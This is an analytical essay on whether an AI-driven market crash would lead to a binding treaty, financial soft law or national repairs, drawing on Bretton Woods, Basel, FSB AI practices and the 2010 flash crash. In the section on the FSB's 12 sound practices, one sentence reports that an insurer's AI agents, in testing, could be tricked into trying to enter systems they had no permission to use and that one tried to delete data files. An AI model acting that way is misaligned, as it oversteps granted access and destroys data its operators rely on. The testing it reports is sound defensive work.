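The best precedent for a binding treaty after an economic collapse is the Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund, which 44 countries negotiated at Bretton Woods in July 1944. During the Great Depression, governments had devalued their currencies to make their exports cheaper and restricted payments to other countries. The Articles limited both. Members had to keep their currencies within 1% of an agreed value. They could change that value only to correct a "fundamental disequilibrium", and the Fund could object if the total change exceeded 10%.

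The treaty imposed real duties on powerful states in an area that governments guard closely. It shows that an economic disaster can lead countries to give up some control over their own money.

The Bretton Woods agreement, however, came fifteen years after the Wall Street crash of 1929, and governments had failed to agree when the damage was at its worst. In 1933, delegates from 66 countries met in London to discuss currencies and trade, but President Roosevelt refused to stabilize the dollar and the conference ended without a significant agreement. Soft law came first, and only among three friendly governments. In 1936, seven years after the crash, the United States, Britain and France issued matching statements, none of them a treaty, promising to avoid competitive devaluation.

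The Second World War then changed who was negotiating. Germany and Japan were enemies and had no seat at Bretton Woods. The United States held most of the world's monetary gold, and Britain badly needed American money. The British economist John Maynard Keynes and the American Treasury official Harry Dexter White had worked on rival drafts since the early 1940s, so their governments had largely settled the text before the conference began.

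This history gives the crisis argument some support. Early drafting clearly helped, and the four conditions fit fairly well. By 1933 the Depression had hurt nearly every major economy, but governments disagreed about its causes and no one had the authority to settle the dispute. By 1944 many officials blamed devaluations and payment controls, and two governments could write most of the rules, though much of their authority came from the war. The Depression gave governments a reason for a treaty, but they probably would not have signed one like it without the war.

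Governments already have the IMF, the G20 and the FSB to build on, so a treaty might come sooner than the last one, which took 15 years. At that pace, a crash in 2027 would lead to a treaty in 2042, long after the AI systems that caused the crash had gone out of use.

The treaty also could not hold its most powerful member to the original terms. In 1971 the United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold at the agreed price, and by 1973 the major currencies were floating. Members later amended the treaty to allow floating rates.

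### A treaty with weak duties

The member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, less than four years after deciding to negotiate it. It is a treaty, but many of its provisions let each country act as its own laws and resources permit, and it denies the WHO any power to order lockdowns or vaccinations. Wilkinson and colleagues note that guidance on fair access to vaccines and on paying for pandemic preparation is missing or non-binding.

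The agreement was also incomplete when the Assembly adopted it. States could not sign the treaty until they had negotiated an annex on sharing samples of dangerous viruses and the benefits of research on them. It would then take effect after 60 states had ratified it. The United States had already left the talks.

A crash could lead to something similar on AI. Governments might sign a treaty promising to share information and cooperate "as appropriate". A forecast of a binding treaty would then technically be correct, even though the treaty might make no noticeable difference to banks and AI companies.

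### Whether the three crises support the conclusion

Wilkinson and colleagues treat the 2008 response as a success and the pandemic response as a failure. But the pandemic response did better if success means states accepting new legal duties. The pandemic led to a treaty, while the financial crisis mainly produced soft law, including Basel III and the FSB.

| Crisis | Shared harm | Existing institutions | Agreed causes | Concentrated authority | Main international result |
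|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2008 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Soft law with large effects on banks |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Widespread but uneven | Mainly national | Largely | Mainly national | Clearer norms, few new arrangements |
| COVID-19 | Yes | Weak | No | No | A treaty with weak duties |

The table follows Wilkinson and colleagues' reading of each crisis, though they do not score the crises this way. If it is roughly right, their four conditions may help governments cooperate effectively without making a treaty more likely, because officials who trust one another and agree on a problem may not need one.

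Three cases are also too few to show which condition mattered. Four conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 16 ways, and three crises cover at most three. The financial crisis had all four conditions, while the pandemic lacked at least two and had only weak institutions. Any of these differences could explain why the responses diverged, and so could something outside the list, such as the decades bank supervisors had already spent working together. To separate the effects of the conditions, researchers would need more crises, including some that met most of the conditions and still led to nothing.

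Chernobyl, which Wilkinson and colleagues mention only briefly, is better evidence that a disaster can produce a treaty quickly than any of their three main cases. Governments adopted two conventions in September 1986, five months after the accident. One requires states to notify others of a nuclear accident that could send radiation across a border, and the other sets out how states should help one another. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on both subjects before the accident, so negotiators already had something to work from.

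But Chernobyl does not fit the condition of shared harm, because the damage was very uneven and one state was plainly responsible. The conventions may have succeeded because they required so little. They set no rules for how countries build or run reactors, and governments did not adopt a treaty on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994.

### How the authors could reply

Wilkinson and colleagues could fairly answer that they never promised a treaty and warned that a crisis may produce bad rules or none. They could add that the 2008 crisis did not test their main advice, because no government had a draft treaty on bank capital ready. Regulators used the bank standards they already had and were used to revising together.

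That reply has some force, but governments had years after 2008 to write a treaty and chose to keep the standards informal. The reply also makes the argument hard to disprove, since anyone can blame a failed negotiation on inadequate preparation. The authors themselves write that globally agreed, binding measures to stop autonomous systems from escalating a crisis are "decades away at best".

Their advice to draft a treaty can still be good even if a treaty is unlikely, because a draft takes little work and officials could use parts of it as soft law if the treaty failed. Judging by the Chernobyl conventions, a duty to warn other countries quickly when an AI failure or attack threatens their banks would have the best chance of becoming binding. The United States and China could accept that duty without opening their models to foreign inspectors.

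## The case that regulators would coordinate without binding rules

For fifty years, central banks and regulators have mostly responded to cross-border bank failures by agreeing on common standards, which each country then wrote into its own law. The simplest forecast is that they would do the same after an AI-driven crash. In October 2026, before any such crash, the FSB finished a set of voluntary practices for financial firms that use AI. It is less certain whether such measures would be enough, because governments can drop a standard as easily as they agreed to it.

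### Why finance runs on soft law

Regulators can agree on non-binding rules quickly. In June 1974 the German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a Cologne bank that had lost heavily on currency trades, before it had paid the dollars it owed to banks abroad. The central banks of the Group of Ten rich economies set up the Basel Committee by the end of that year. In 1975, without needing approval from any parliament, the Committee agreed on how a bank's home country and the countries where it had branches should divide the work of supervising it.

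A non-binding agreement is also easy to revise. When the Luxembourg subsidiary of the Italian bank Banco Ambrosiano collapsed in 1982, neither Italy nor Luxembourg accepted responsibility for it, and the Basel Committee rewrote its agreement the next year. The Committee added minimum standards in 1992, after regulators had closed BCCI, a bank that hid huge frauds by dividing its business among countries. Rules on AI would probably need revising more often. When the FSB first reported on AI in finance, in 2017, nobody was selling ordinary investors a trading agent built on a language model, so a treaty drafted that year would probably not have covered such agents.

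The rules also have to be detailed. A requirement that banks test their trading models achieves little unless it specifies which market conditions to test, how often to repeat the test, and what counts as a failure. Ministers and diplomats rarely know enough to settle such questions, so they would leave them to supervisors whether or not the rules were binding.

Those supervisors usually cannot sign a treaty. In the United States, only the president can make treaties, with the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. But Federal Reserve officials can agree to a standard in Basel and then adopt it for American banks through the Fed's ordinary rule-making.

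The American law professor Chris Brummer, in *Why Soft Law Dominates International Finance* (2010), argues that non-binding agreements are easy to negotiate partly because governments can leave them without much difficulty. A government that is unsure what a standard will cost its banks can accept it and withdraw later. But he also thinks that soft law in finance is more coercive than its name suggests. A regulator that breaks its word finds other regulators less willing to help. Investors may charge more to lend to banks from a country with a poor reputation, and international bodies can publish critical assessments or restrict a country's membership.

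Those pressures depend on someone wanting to apply them, and investors who earn more from a lightly regulated market may instead reward the country that broke its word, at least until something goes wrong.

### When countries copy a rule and when they undercut it

The political scientist Beth Simmons studied that problem in *The International Politics of Harmonization* (2001). In her account, a dominant financial center, above all the United States, adopts a new rule for its own reasons. The outcome then depends on whether other countries gain more by copying the rule or by undercutting it, and on how much undercutting would hurt the dominant center.

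Simmons uses bank capital as her example of a rule worth copying. After the Latin American debt crisis of 1982, Congress told American regulators to make banks hold more capital, and the banks complained that Japanese competitors, which held less, could lend more cheaply. The United States and Britain agreed on a common measure in January 1987, and in 1988 the Basel Committee set minimum capital at 8% of a bank's assets, weighted by risk. In Simmons's account, other countries had their own reason to follow, because lenders see a bank with little capital as unsafe.

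Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors disputed that the copying was voluntary. They argued in *Redistributive Cooperation* (1998) that American politicians used the accord to shift costs onto Japanese banks. Even if they are right, the standard spread without a treaty.

Money laundering creates the opposite incentive, because a small financial center can earn fees by having weaker rules than New York or London and asking customers no questions. The large economies put pressure on such places through the Financial Action Task Force, a body they had created to set standards against money laundering. In June 2000 it published a list of 15 uncooperative countries and territories and told banks to take special care with business from them. It added others the following year. The list was empty by October 2006, after the governments concerned had changed their laws or practices, even though the Task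 Force's standards were not legally binding.

Rules on AI trading could fall into either group. Other countries have a reason to copy a testing rule if clients prefer banks that have tested their models, but if untested models earn more in calm years, some countries will allow them in order to attract business. A crash would make clients more cautious for a while. But both of Simmons's examples begin with a dominant center that wants a strict rule. If the United States preferred light regulation of AI in finance, other countries would have no strict American rule to copy and little power to impose their own rules on American banks inside the United States.

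### A game between two countries

A simple game shows how a crash could lead countries to adopt stricter rules without a treaty, and why the change might not last. Suppose countries A and B each choose strict or lax rules for AI trading. The numbers show how well each country does, with A's result first.

| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A is lax** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

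If B is strict, A gets 3 by being strict too but 4 by being lax, because trading firms move to the easier market. If B is lax, A gets 1 by being strict and 2 by being lax. A therefore prefers to be lax whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 2, although they would each have had 3 if both had been strict.

Now suppose that a crash makes laxity cost 2 more, perhaps because voters punish governments that look careless and clients avoid their markets.

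| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **A is lax** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

A now does better with strict rules whether B is strict (3 instead of 2) or lax (1 instead of 0). The same is true for B, so both choose strict rules and neither needs a treaty to keep the other strict.

This lasts only while the extra cost of laxity is above 1. If the cost starts at 2 and shrinks by a quarter each year as memories fade, it is 1.5 after one year, about 1.1 after two and about 0.8 after three, when each country again prefers to be lax.

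Governments would be most willing to sign a treaty just after the crash, when they would be strict anyway, but they would need it only later. The WHO's members took nearly three and a half years to negotiate and adopt the Pandemic Agreement. At that speed, and with these invented numbers, both countries would have returned to lax rules before the treaty was ready. A government that foresaw this might still hurry to sign, but the treaty would change its later choice only if it included a penalty for breaking the rules. Once memories of the crash had faded completely, that penalty would have to be greater than 1.

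Some of the game's simplifications make soft law look weaker than it is. Real regulators meet several times a year for decades. If A expects B to respond to laxity by staying lax from then on, being lax gets A 4 instead of 3 this year, but 2 instead of 3 in every later year. Staying strict is then worthwhile for any country that values next year's result at least half as much as this year's. This works only if each country can see what the other is doing, which is why regulators put so much effort into reviewing one another.

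The game's other omissions make soft law look stronger than it is. A country can keep a strict rule on paper but enforce it weakly, which reviewers may not notice. Governments also listen to banks and AI companies, which may profit from lax rules even when the country as a whole does not. In the game, everyone also blames lax AI rules for the crash. If officials blamed debt instead, as they well might after a crash caused by herding, the crash might hardly make lax AI rules less attractive.

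### The FSB's work on AI

The FSB has published a series of documents on AI, each with a slightly different audience.

| Date | Document | Audience | What the FSB or its chair asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | First report on AI in finance | Mainly national authorities | Watch how firms use AI and assess the risks |
| November 2024 | Update on AI and financial stability | National authorities and standard-setting bodies | Collect better data, check whether existing rules are adequate, build expertise |
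| October 2025 | Report on monitoring AI | National authorities | Use suitable indicators of AI use and of dependence on suppliers |
| June and October 2026 | 12 sound practices, in draft and final form | Boards and senior managers of financial firms | Consult the practices when deciding how to use AI |
| August 2026 | Letter from the FSB's chair | G20 finance ministers and central bank governors | Support safe release of AI models and stronger defenses against cyberattack |

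The FSB's 2017 report, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in financial services*, identified two problems that still worry supervisors. Financial firms might come to depend on a few technology companies outside the reach of financial regulators, and the models' decisions might be impossible to explain or audit. The FSB did not publish its next full assessment, *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, until 2024. That report added the risks of many firms trading alike, cyberattacks, and weak control over models and data.

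Regulators could not measure most of this. The 2025 monitoring report found that national authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI, had no agreed definitions, and struggled to compare what firms told them or to judge which uses of AI were critical. After a crash, those gaps would make it harder for countries to agree on its cause. A common set of indicators is still useful, because regulators who collect the same data have some chance of agreeing on what it shows.

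### The 12 sound practices

The FSB published its draft practices on 10 June 2026, took comments until 22 July and released the final version on 15 October. Four of the practices concern how a firm is run. Its board should set the direction for AI, make clear who is responsible, include AI in the firm's ordinary risk management, and keep its methods up to date. The other eight cover an AI system from planning to use. The firm should judge how risky the system is, choose a suitable model, keep the data accurate and secure, understand how the system reaches its results, and test it regularly. It should also match the level of human control to the risk, prepare for cyberattacks, and manage its dependence on outside suppliers.

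DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that a large life insurer found during testing that its AI agents could be tricked into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and that one tried to delete data files. The final version covers AI agents, record-keeping, transparency and suppliers in more detail than the draft.

The FSB's consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), describes a "menu" of practices that firms could use and says that they "are not intended to establish an international standard". Small firms and those with low-risk uses may need only some of the practices. Following them does not excuse a firm from its own country's laws. DIGIT reports that the final version is also not binding.

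The practices have a weaker legal form than the Basel standards, because regulators have recommended them to firms but have made no commitments to one another. A country whose banks all ignored the list would not be breaking even an informal commitment.

The practices would also prepare a bank better for a cyberattack or a supplier's failure than for herding, in which many firms make the same trades at once. Each practice concerns only what one firm does with its own systems. A bank could test its trading model thoroughly, keep a person in charge and still sell at the same moment as fifty other careful banks. It also cannot see how many of its rivals depend on the same supplier, though a regulator that collects data from all of them can.

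The law firm Orrick (2026) notes that the FSB did not develop its practices to address the risks of frontier AI models, although some of the practices would help firms respond to those risks.

### Andrew Bailey's letter to the G20

Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB, addressed frontier models more directly in a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors in late August 2026. He expected trouble from both AI's abilities and investors' bets on it. Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026) reports that he worried about investors borrowing to buy shares at high prices, and about AI companies and cloud firms investing in one another, which could carry losses across markets and borders. He warned that a large shock could expose several weaknesses at once.

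His most immediate concern was cyberattacks. He asked financial firms to make sure they could rebuild critical systems and data from "bare metal", meaning empty machines, and to attend to the resilience of their main technology suppliers. He told firms and authorities to expect more software flaws and less time to fix them.

Bailey's letter also asked governments to make "safe and responsible model release and deployment on a global basis" a priority (quoted in Vasques, 2026, *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns*). AI developers make release decisions, so he was asking ministers to act on the companies that build models as well as the banks that use them.

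But he left the means open. In announcing the letter, the FSB (2026) referred only to "appropriate steps" by each jurisdiction and mentioned no treaty or common legal duty. It said it was considering what it could do itself "within its mandate and expertise", which do not cover the training of AI models. The finance ministers who received the letter could, however, take the request to colleagues with more power over AI developers.

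Bailey wrote that "AI will not respect national borders" and that differences between countries' laws and defenses "may themselves become a source of vulnerability". That reasoning could support a minimum standard for every country, though he stopped well short of proposing one. If a weakly defended country can endanger the rest, the others have a reason to insist on such a standard, as the large economies did with money laundering.

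### What the United States wants

The United States held the G20 presidency in 2026 and asked the FSB to work on AI. Basar (2026), in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*, lists AI among the subjects of the reports that the FSB delivered at the presidency's request. An FSB official quoted in FinTech Global's *New FSB framework targets AI risks in financial sector* (2026) called the final report "a US G20 deliverable".

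The FSB committee responsible, which covers supervisory and regulatory cooperation, also has an American chair, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision. Ho Hern Shin of Singapore's central bank led its group on AI. In a speech in July, Bowman said low-risk uses of AI should face lighter regulation. She also said she was working with regulators around the world to emphasize innovation in banking (Campbell 2026, *Bowman*).

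The 12 practices fit that position well. They help firms use more AI, place light demands on low-risk uses, and leave each government free to do as it likes. Washington's support for them is therefore good evidence that the United States will coordinate on AI in finance, but weak evidence that it would accept anything stricter.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a harder line on "non-state actors." After the G20 finance ministers met in September, he said that Presidents Trump and Xi would discuss AI and that more guardrails were needed to stop such actors from building their own models (Hussein and Rugaber, 2026, *Bessent says 19 finance ministers agreed 'cheap exports' are unsustainable*). Such guardrails would restrict outsiders more than the large American developers. Bessent did criticize those companies, but for doing a "horrendous job" of explaining themselves to the public.

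In 2025 the FSB presented a new plan on climate risks but paused further policy work amid an American retreat from the subject, according to a Reuters report carried by 106.5 The Buzz. The work could stop without any country breaking a promise. An effort on AI that American officials now lead could stall in the same way if their successors have other priorities, although those successors could hardly ignore the subject just after a crash.

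### What the G20 agreed in 2026

The G20's finance ministers and central bank governors met in Asheville, North Carolina, on 31 August and 1 September, just after Bailey's letter, and failed to agree on a joint statement for reasons unrelated to AI. China objected to passages on wars and the Strait of Hormuz, on trade imbalances and on government debt (Brown, 2026, *China's objections derail G20 finance statement*). The United States instead published a chair's statement, which said that every member except China had agreed to the disputed language.

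That statement gave AI little space. The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto counted 41 commitments in it, including six on financial regulation and one on AI itself. Innovation ministers, who met in nearby Chapel Hill the same week, covered AI at greater length.

Those ministers, including China's, pledged to cooperate on AI, according to MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026). They also issued AI "prosperity objectives", which open with the promise of higher productivity, faster growth and new jobs through widespread use of AI. Governments can agree on promoting AI much more easily than on restraining it, so the Chapel Hill statement is weak evidence of what they would do after a disaster.

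The finance ministers met again in Bangkok on 15 October, the day the FSB released its final practices. Basar reports that Bailey wrote in his letter for that meeting that safe adoption of AI would remain an important part of the FSB's agenda in 2027. By early December, the list of practices was still the year's main result on AI in finance. G20 leaders were due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

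The meetings suggest that officials can continue technical work while their ministers disagree. The FSB, of which China is a member, still finished the practices six weeks after China refused to sign the Asheville text. Continuing that work would be much harder in a crash, because ministers would want a say in anything that determined which country's banks or AI companies paid for the damage.

### Whether this would be enough after a severe crash

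A list of voluntary practices seems a weak response to a crash that closes banks. Firms may ignore it, and it does little about the risk of many firms selling at once. Regulators have also struggled to carry out stronger agreements. The FSB (2025) reported that members had not fully or consistently implemented the G20's earlier financial reforms, and that this left the financial system vulnerable to shocks. Governments had promised to adopt those reforms, so they may do even less to carry out voluntary practices.

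The FSB had also planned to write less new policy. *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, October 2025) said that it would focus more on monitoring and helping with reforms that members had already agreed. That is a sensible response to patchy compliance, but it leaves less time to design rules for a technology that changes every few months.

A defender of soft law would answer that regulators wrote the practices in a year without a crisis, at the request of a government that wanted banks to use more AI. The practices show what regulators could agree on before a crash, and the two-country game suggests they would accept more after one. Members could turn the same text into a standard by committing to require some of the practices by a set date and to review one another's progress, as they did with Basel III. Officials could make that change in months,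 without asking any legislature to ratify it.

Even the voluntary version may influence supervisors and banks. In *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), a guide for financial companies, the law firm Skadden expects the practices to influence supervisors and advises firms to compare their own arrangements with them. A supervisor who finds that a bank has no list of its AI systems can now point to a document that the supervisor's own country helped to write. Banks that operate in many countries may also prefer one set of expectations to a different set in each. The trade association GFMA (2026) welcomed the FSB's leadership in its comments on the draft, though it might have been less supportive if the practices had been compulsory.

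This answer is persuasive for a cyberattack or a supplier's failure. The practices already cover both, and supervisors could make them stricter bank by bank, as the ECB did when it ordered banks to submit plans for defending themselves. The answer is less persuasive for herding, because regulators would need data on the models that firms in several countries were using. They could agree to share that data through a memorandum like IOSCO's, which is also soft law, but nobody has yet shown what they should do with it. For example, a limit on how many banks may use one model would raise the awkward question of which banks had to give it up.

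A treaty would be no better than non-binding rules at stopping a panic, so the severity of the crash is a weaker argument for a treaty than it first appears. While prices were falling, central banks would have to lend and exchanges would have to halt trading, using powers they already have. Common rules, binding or not, would come afterwards, to prevent the next crash. A treaty's main advantage would come years later, when a government had forgotten why the rules existed and wanted to loosen them to attract business.

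Soft law among financial regulators is weakest on the boldest part of Bailey's letter. A supervisor can forbid a bank to use a model that has failed a test, which would give a developer with many banking customers a good reason to fix it. But that ban would not stop an attacker who has downloaded a powerful model, and most of the FSB's members do not supervise the company that decides whether to release it.

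## The case that each country would repair its own markets

A market crash might not lead to even an informal international agreement. The flash crash of 6 May 2010 is the closest precedent for a crash caused by AI trading systems, because automated programs did much of the selling and nobody has shown that anyone intended the result. Prices recovered most of the sudden drop within half an hour. American regulators approved the first new rule five weeks later, and no treaty followed.

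### The flash crash, minute by minute

In the American markets involved, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees shares and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures. Their staffs released joint findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) carried an edited version of their summary.

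Investors were already nervous that day about government debt in Europe, and by 2:30 p.m. in New York the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5%. Waiting orders to buy the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, had fallen since early morning from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its program targeted sales equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and finished in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of at least that size, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

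High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and seldom hold much for long, bought some of the contracts and soon resold them. The resales added to trading volume, which made the program sell faster. If traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute, a program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume sells about 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts among themselves until volume reaches 20,000, the program sells about 1,800, even though no new investor wants to buy.

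Between 2:41 and 2:44 the E-Mini fell about 3%. Then, in under 15 seconds starting at 2:45:13, fast traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts, about half the total volume, while adding only about 200 to their own holdings. The staffs called this a "hot-potato" effect. The price fell another 1.7% in those seconds, and outstanding buy orders shrank to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

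At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. More buyers came forward, and the price steadied. CME Group, the exchange's owner, testified that the contract then rallied more than 40 points from about 1,056. The mutual fund's program had sold only about 35,000 contracts before the pause. It sold the rest by 2:51, while prices were rising, so the sale did harm only when buyers were scarce.

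Many individual shares kept falling after the futures began to recover. Trading firms had set their systems to stop if prices moved too far, and many stopped at about the same time. Some firms suspected bad data, while others feared a disaster they had not yet heard about. With few firms still trading, some orders were filled at placeholder quotes, which dealers post to satisfy exchange rules when they do not want to trade. A few shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000.

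More than 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price. But over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 securities, took place at prices at least 60% above or below it. After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulatory body, agreed to cancel those trades. Sales at half the earlier price still stood. The main indices ended the day about 3% down.

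### The dispute over causes

CME defended the mutual fund's sale as a legitimate hedge that made up 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume, and less than 9% of volume while the program was running, in a statement quoted by the finance blog Misunderstood Finance (2010). Waddell & Reed, which the press identified as the seller, had said in May that it was one of possibly 250 firms trading the contract at the time, CNNMoney (2010) reported. Several traders interviewed for Euromoney's *Securities trading* also doubted that the sale caused the crash.

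CME's percentages are inconclusive because fast traders inflated the volume by reselling the same contracts. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors reducing their holdings sold over 80,000 contracts, while those adding to theirs bought only about 50,000. The program's 35,000 sales exceeded that gap, so without them there would have been enough buyers if everyone else had acted the same way. But most other days would have had more buyers to begin with, and CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010) concluded in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit".

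In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied confidential records of every E-Mini trade from 3 to 6 May, covering more than 15,000 accounts. They identified accounts that bought and sold all day while holding little, and classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. These traders responded to price changes during the crash much as they had on the previous three days. In any given second they tended to buy when the price rose and sell when it fell, while slower dealers normally did the opposite. The two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

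In an earlier version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that the fast traders did not trigger the crash but made prices more volatile. A program that always sells quickly when prices fall can do harm in a crash without malfunctioning. After an AI-driven crash, investigators who looked only for a faulty model might therefore find nothing wrong.

Five years later, in April 2015, American prosecutors announced charges against another suspect, Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel, to mislead other traders about supply and demand. On 6 May 2010 his program had kept as much as $200 million of sell orders in the E-Mini market, at least a fifth of all those waiting. Sarao pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016, and in 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to time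 already served and a year of home confinement.

His part in the crash is still in dispute, partly because he had switched the program off a few minutes before the steepest fall. His case does show that a trader in one country can disturb a market in another. But American prosecutors could charge him under American law, and Britain sent him to Chicago under an existing extradition treaty.

### What American regulators changed

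| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| June 2010 | The SEC approves a five-minute pause in any S&P 500 share whose price moves 10% within five minutes. By June 2011 pauses cover all exchange-listed shares. |
| September 2010 | The SEC approves clearer rules for cancelling mistaken trades. |
| November 2010 | The SEC bans placeholder quotes far from the market price and requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange. |
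| May 2012 | The SEC approves price bands for individual shares and lower thresholds for market-wide halts, both of which start in 2013. |
| July 2012 | The SEC orders the exchanges to build an audit trail of orders and trades in shares and options. Brokers begin reporting to it in 2020. |
| April 2019 | The SEC makes the price bands permanent. |

The rule on order checks requires brokers to block orders that exceed a customer's credit limit or look like mistakes. The rule might not have stopped the mutual fund, whose program sent many small, valid orders. The audit trail is for investigators, who in 2010 needed nearly five months to explain about half an hour of trading. It can help them identify who sent an order, but not which AI model chose it.

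The price bands, officially called Limit Up–Limit Down, replaced the pauses of 2010. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* explains that a pause began only after a trade at an extreme price, so a single mistaken trade could trigger one. The price bands prevent trades at extreme prices.

Suppose a large company's shares have averaged $100 over the past five minutes. Trades in those shares must stay within 5% of that average, and trades in most other companies' shares within 10% of theirs, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*. The large company's shares therefore cannot trade below $95 or above $105, even if a faulty program offers them at $60. If the price reaches $95 and does not move back within 15 seconds, trading generally pauses for five minutes, according to FINRA.

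The band moves with the average price, so if the average drops to $97, the lower limit drops to $92.15. A share that fell steadily by 1% a minute would stay only about 2.5% below its five-minute average, so it could lose roughly a quarter of its value in half an hour without triggering a trading pause. Price bands prevent sudden jumps and obvious mistakes, but they do little to stop a steady fall.

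The market-wide halts depend on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close. Before 3:25 p.m., a fall of 7% stops trading in all shares for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% stops it for another 15. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day. The earlier thresholds were falls of 10%, 20% and 30% in the Dow, and the flash crash reached none of them.

The AI sell-off of November 2026 did not reach even the lower thresholds. On 5 November the S&P 500 fell 4.4% and the more technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 5.5%, according to AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). The larger loss that built up over several weeks could not trigger a halt, because halts depend on a single day's fall.

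### The halts that followed the 1987 crash

Market-wide halts date from a much worse crash on 19 October 1987, when the Dow fell 22.6%, still its largest one-day percentage loss. Many large investors had bought "portfolio insurance", a computer-guided strategy of selling more futures as share prices fell. In January 1988 a presidential commission under Nicholas Brady, a banker who later became Treasury secretary, recommended coordinated trading halts, and American exchanges introduced them that October. The price limits on American futures also date from the 1987 crash, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2020).

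Nearly every large stock market fell sharply in October 1987, so governments shared the kind of harm that Wilkinson and colleagues consider important for cooperation. They still made most of their repairs at home. Hong Kong, for example, closed its stock exchange for four days during the crash, and prices fell by a third when it reopened. Hong Kong's government responded by creating a new securities regulator.

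American circuit breakers first halted trading on 27 October 1997. The Dow had fallen 350 points by 2:35 p.m., which triggered a half-hour break. It fell another 200 points within 25 minutes of reopening, and the exchanges closed for the day. Officials feared that such low thresholds encouraged panic selling by investors rushing to get out before the next halt. In 1998 the SEC approved new thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%, then about 900, 1,800 and 2,700 points, as the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New ‘Circuit Breakers’ for Stock Trading* reported.

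### European law and international guidance

The EU set its own rules for automated trading in MiFID II, a securities markets law that has applied since January 2018. Exchanges must be able to halt or limit trading when prices move sharply, though each exchange sets its own thresholds. Firms that trade by algorithm must test their systems, limit the orders they can send, and have a "kill" function that cancels all their unfilled orders at once. These duties bind companies in every member state. The EU could adopt such a law because it already had a parliament and courts with authority over its members, and there are no worldwide equivalents.

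Britain kept these rules when it left the EU. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, but an algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges before the trader cancelled the rest. The main Stockholm index briefly fell about 8%. In 2024 British regulators fined Citigroup nearly £62 million over the mistake, which had hurt investors in Sweden.

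International guidance arrived after many of the national rules. In November 2010 the G20 asked IOSCO, the association of securities regulators, for recommendations on new trading technology. In 2011 IOSCO advised regulators to consider whether exchanges should have ways to control volatility. Its *Mechanisms Used By Trading Venues To Manage Extreme Volatility* (2018) recommended that every exchange have such controls, adjust them to its own market and share information with other exchanges. None of this guidance is binding, but 86% of the exchanges that answered a 2016 industry survey already had circuit breakers.

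### How the repairs performed

The price bands had their first severe test on 24 August 2015, when American shares plunged at the opening after Chinese shares fell. Exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Some funds sold for far less than the shares they held were worth. Sometimes trading resumed at a poor price, the new band formed around that price, and trading soon paused again. Markets Media noted that the bands could stop a share from recovering after a sharp drop.

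American regulators and exchanges then changed the rules. Since November 2017, exchanges have had to wait for a paused share's main exchange to hold an auction to find a fair price before they resume trading in it. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) cites evidence that the bands reduced extreme price swings and cancelled trades. In over 90% of cases, a price that reached the edge of its band moved back within five seconds. The exchanges that run the system supplied much of the evidence, but the SEC's own economists reached similar conclusions.

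China's market-wide circuit breaker failed almost at once. From the start of January 2016, a 5% fall in the CSI 300 index of large Chinese companies halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall ended it for the day. Both limits were hit on 4 January, the first trading day, and again on 7 January, when the market was open for less than 15 minutes in total. Regulators suspended the breaker that evening. The thresholds were so close together that investors had good reason to sell immediately after the first halt.

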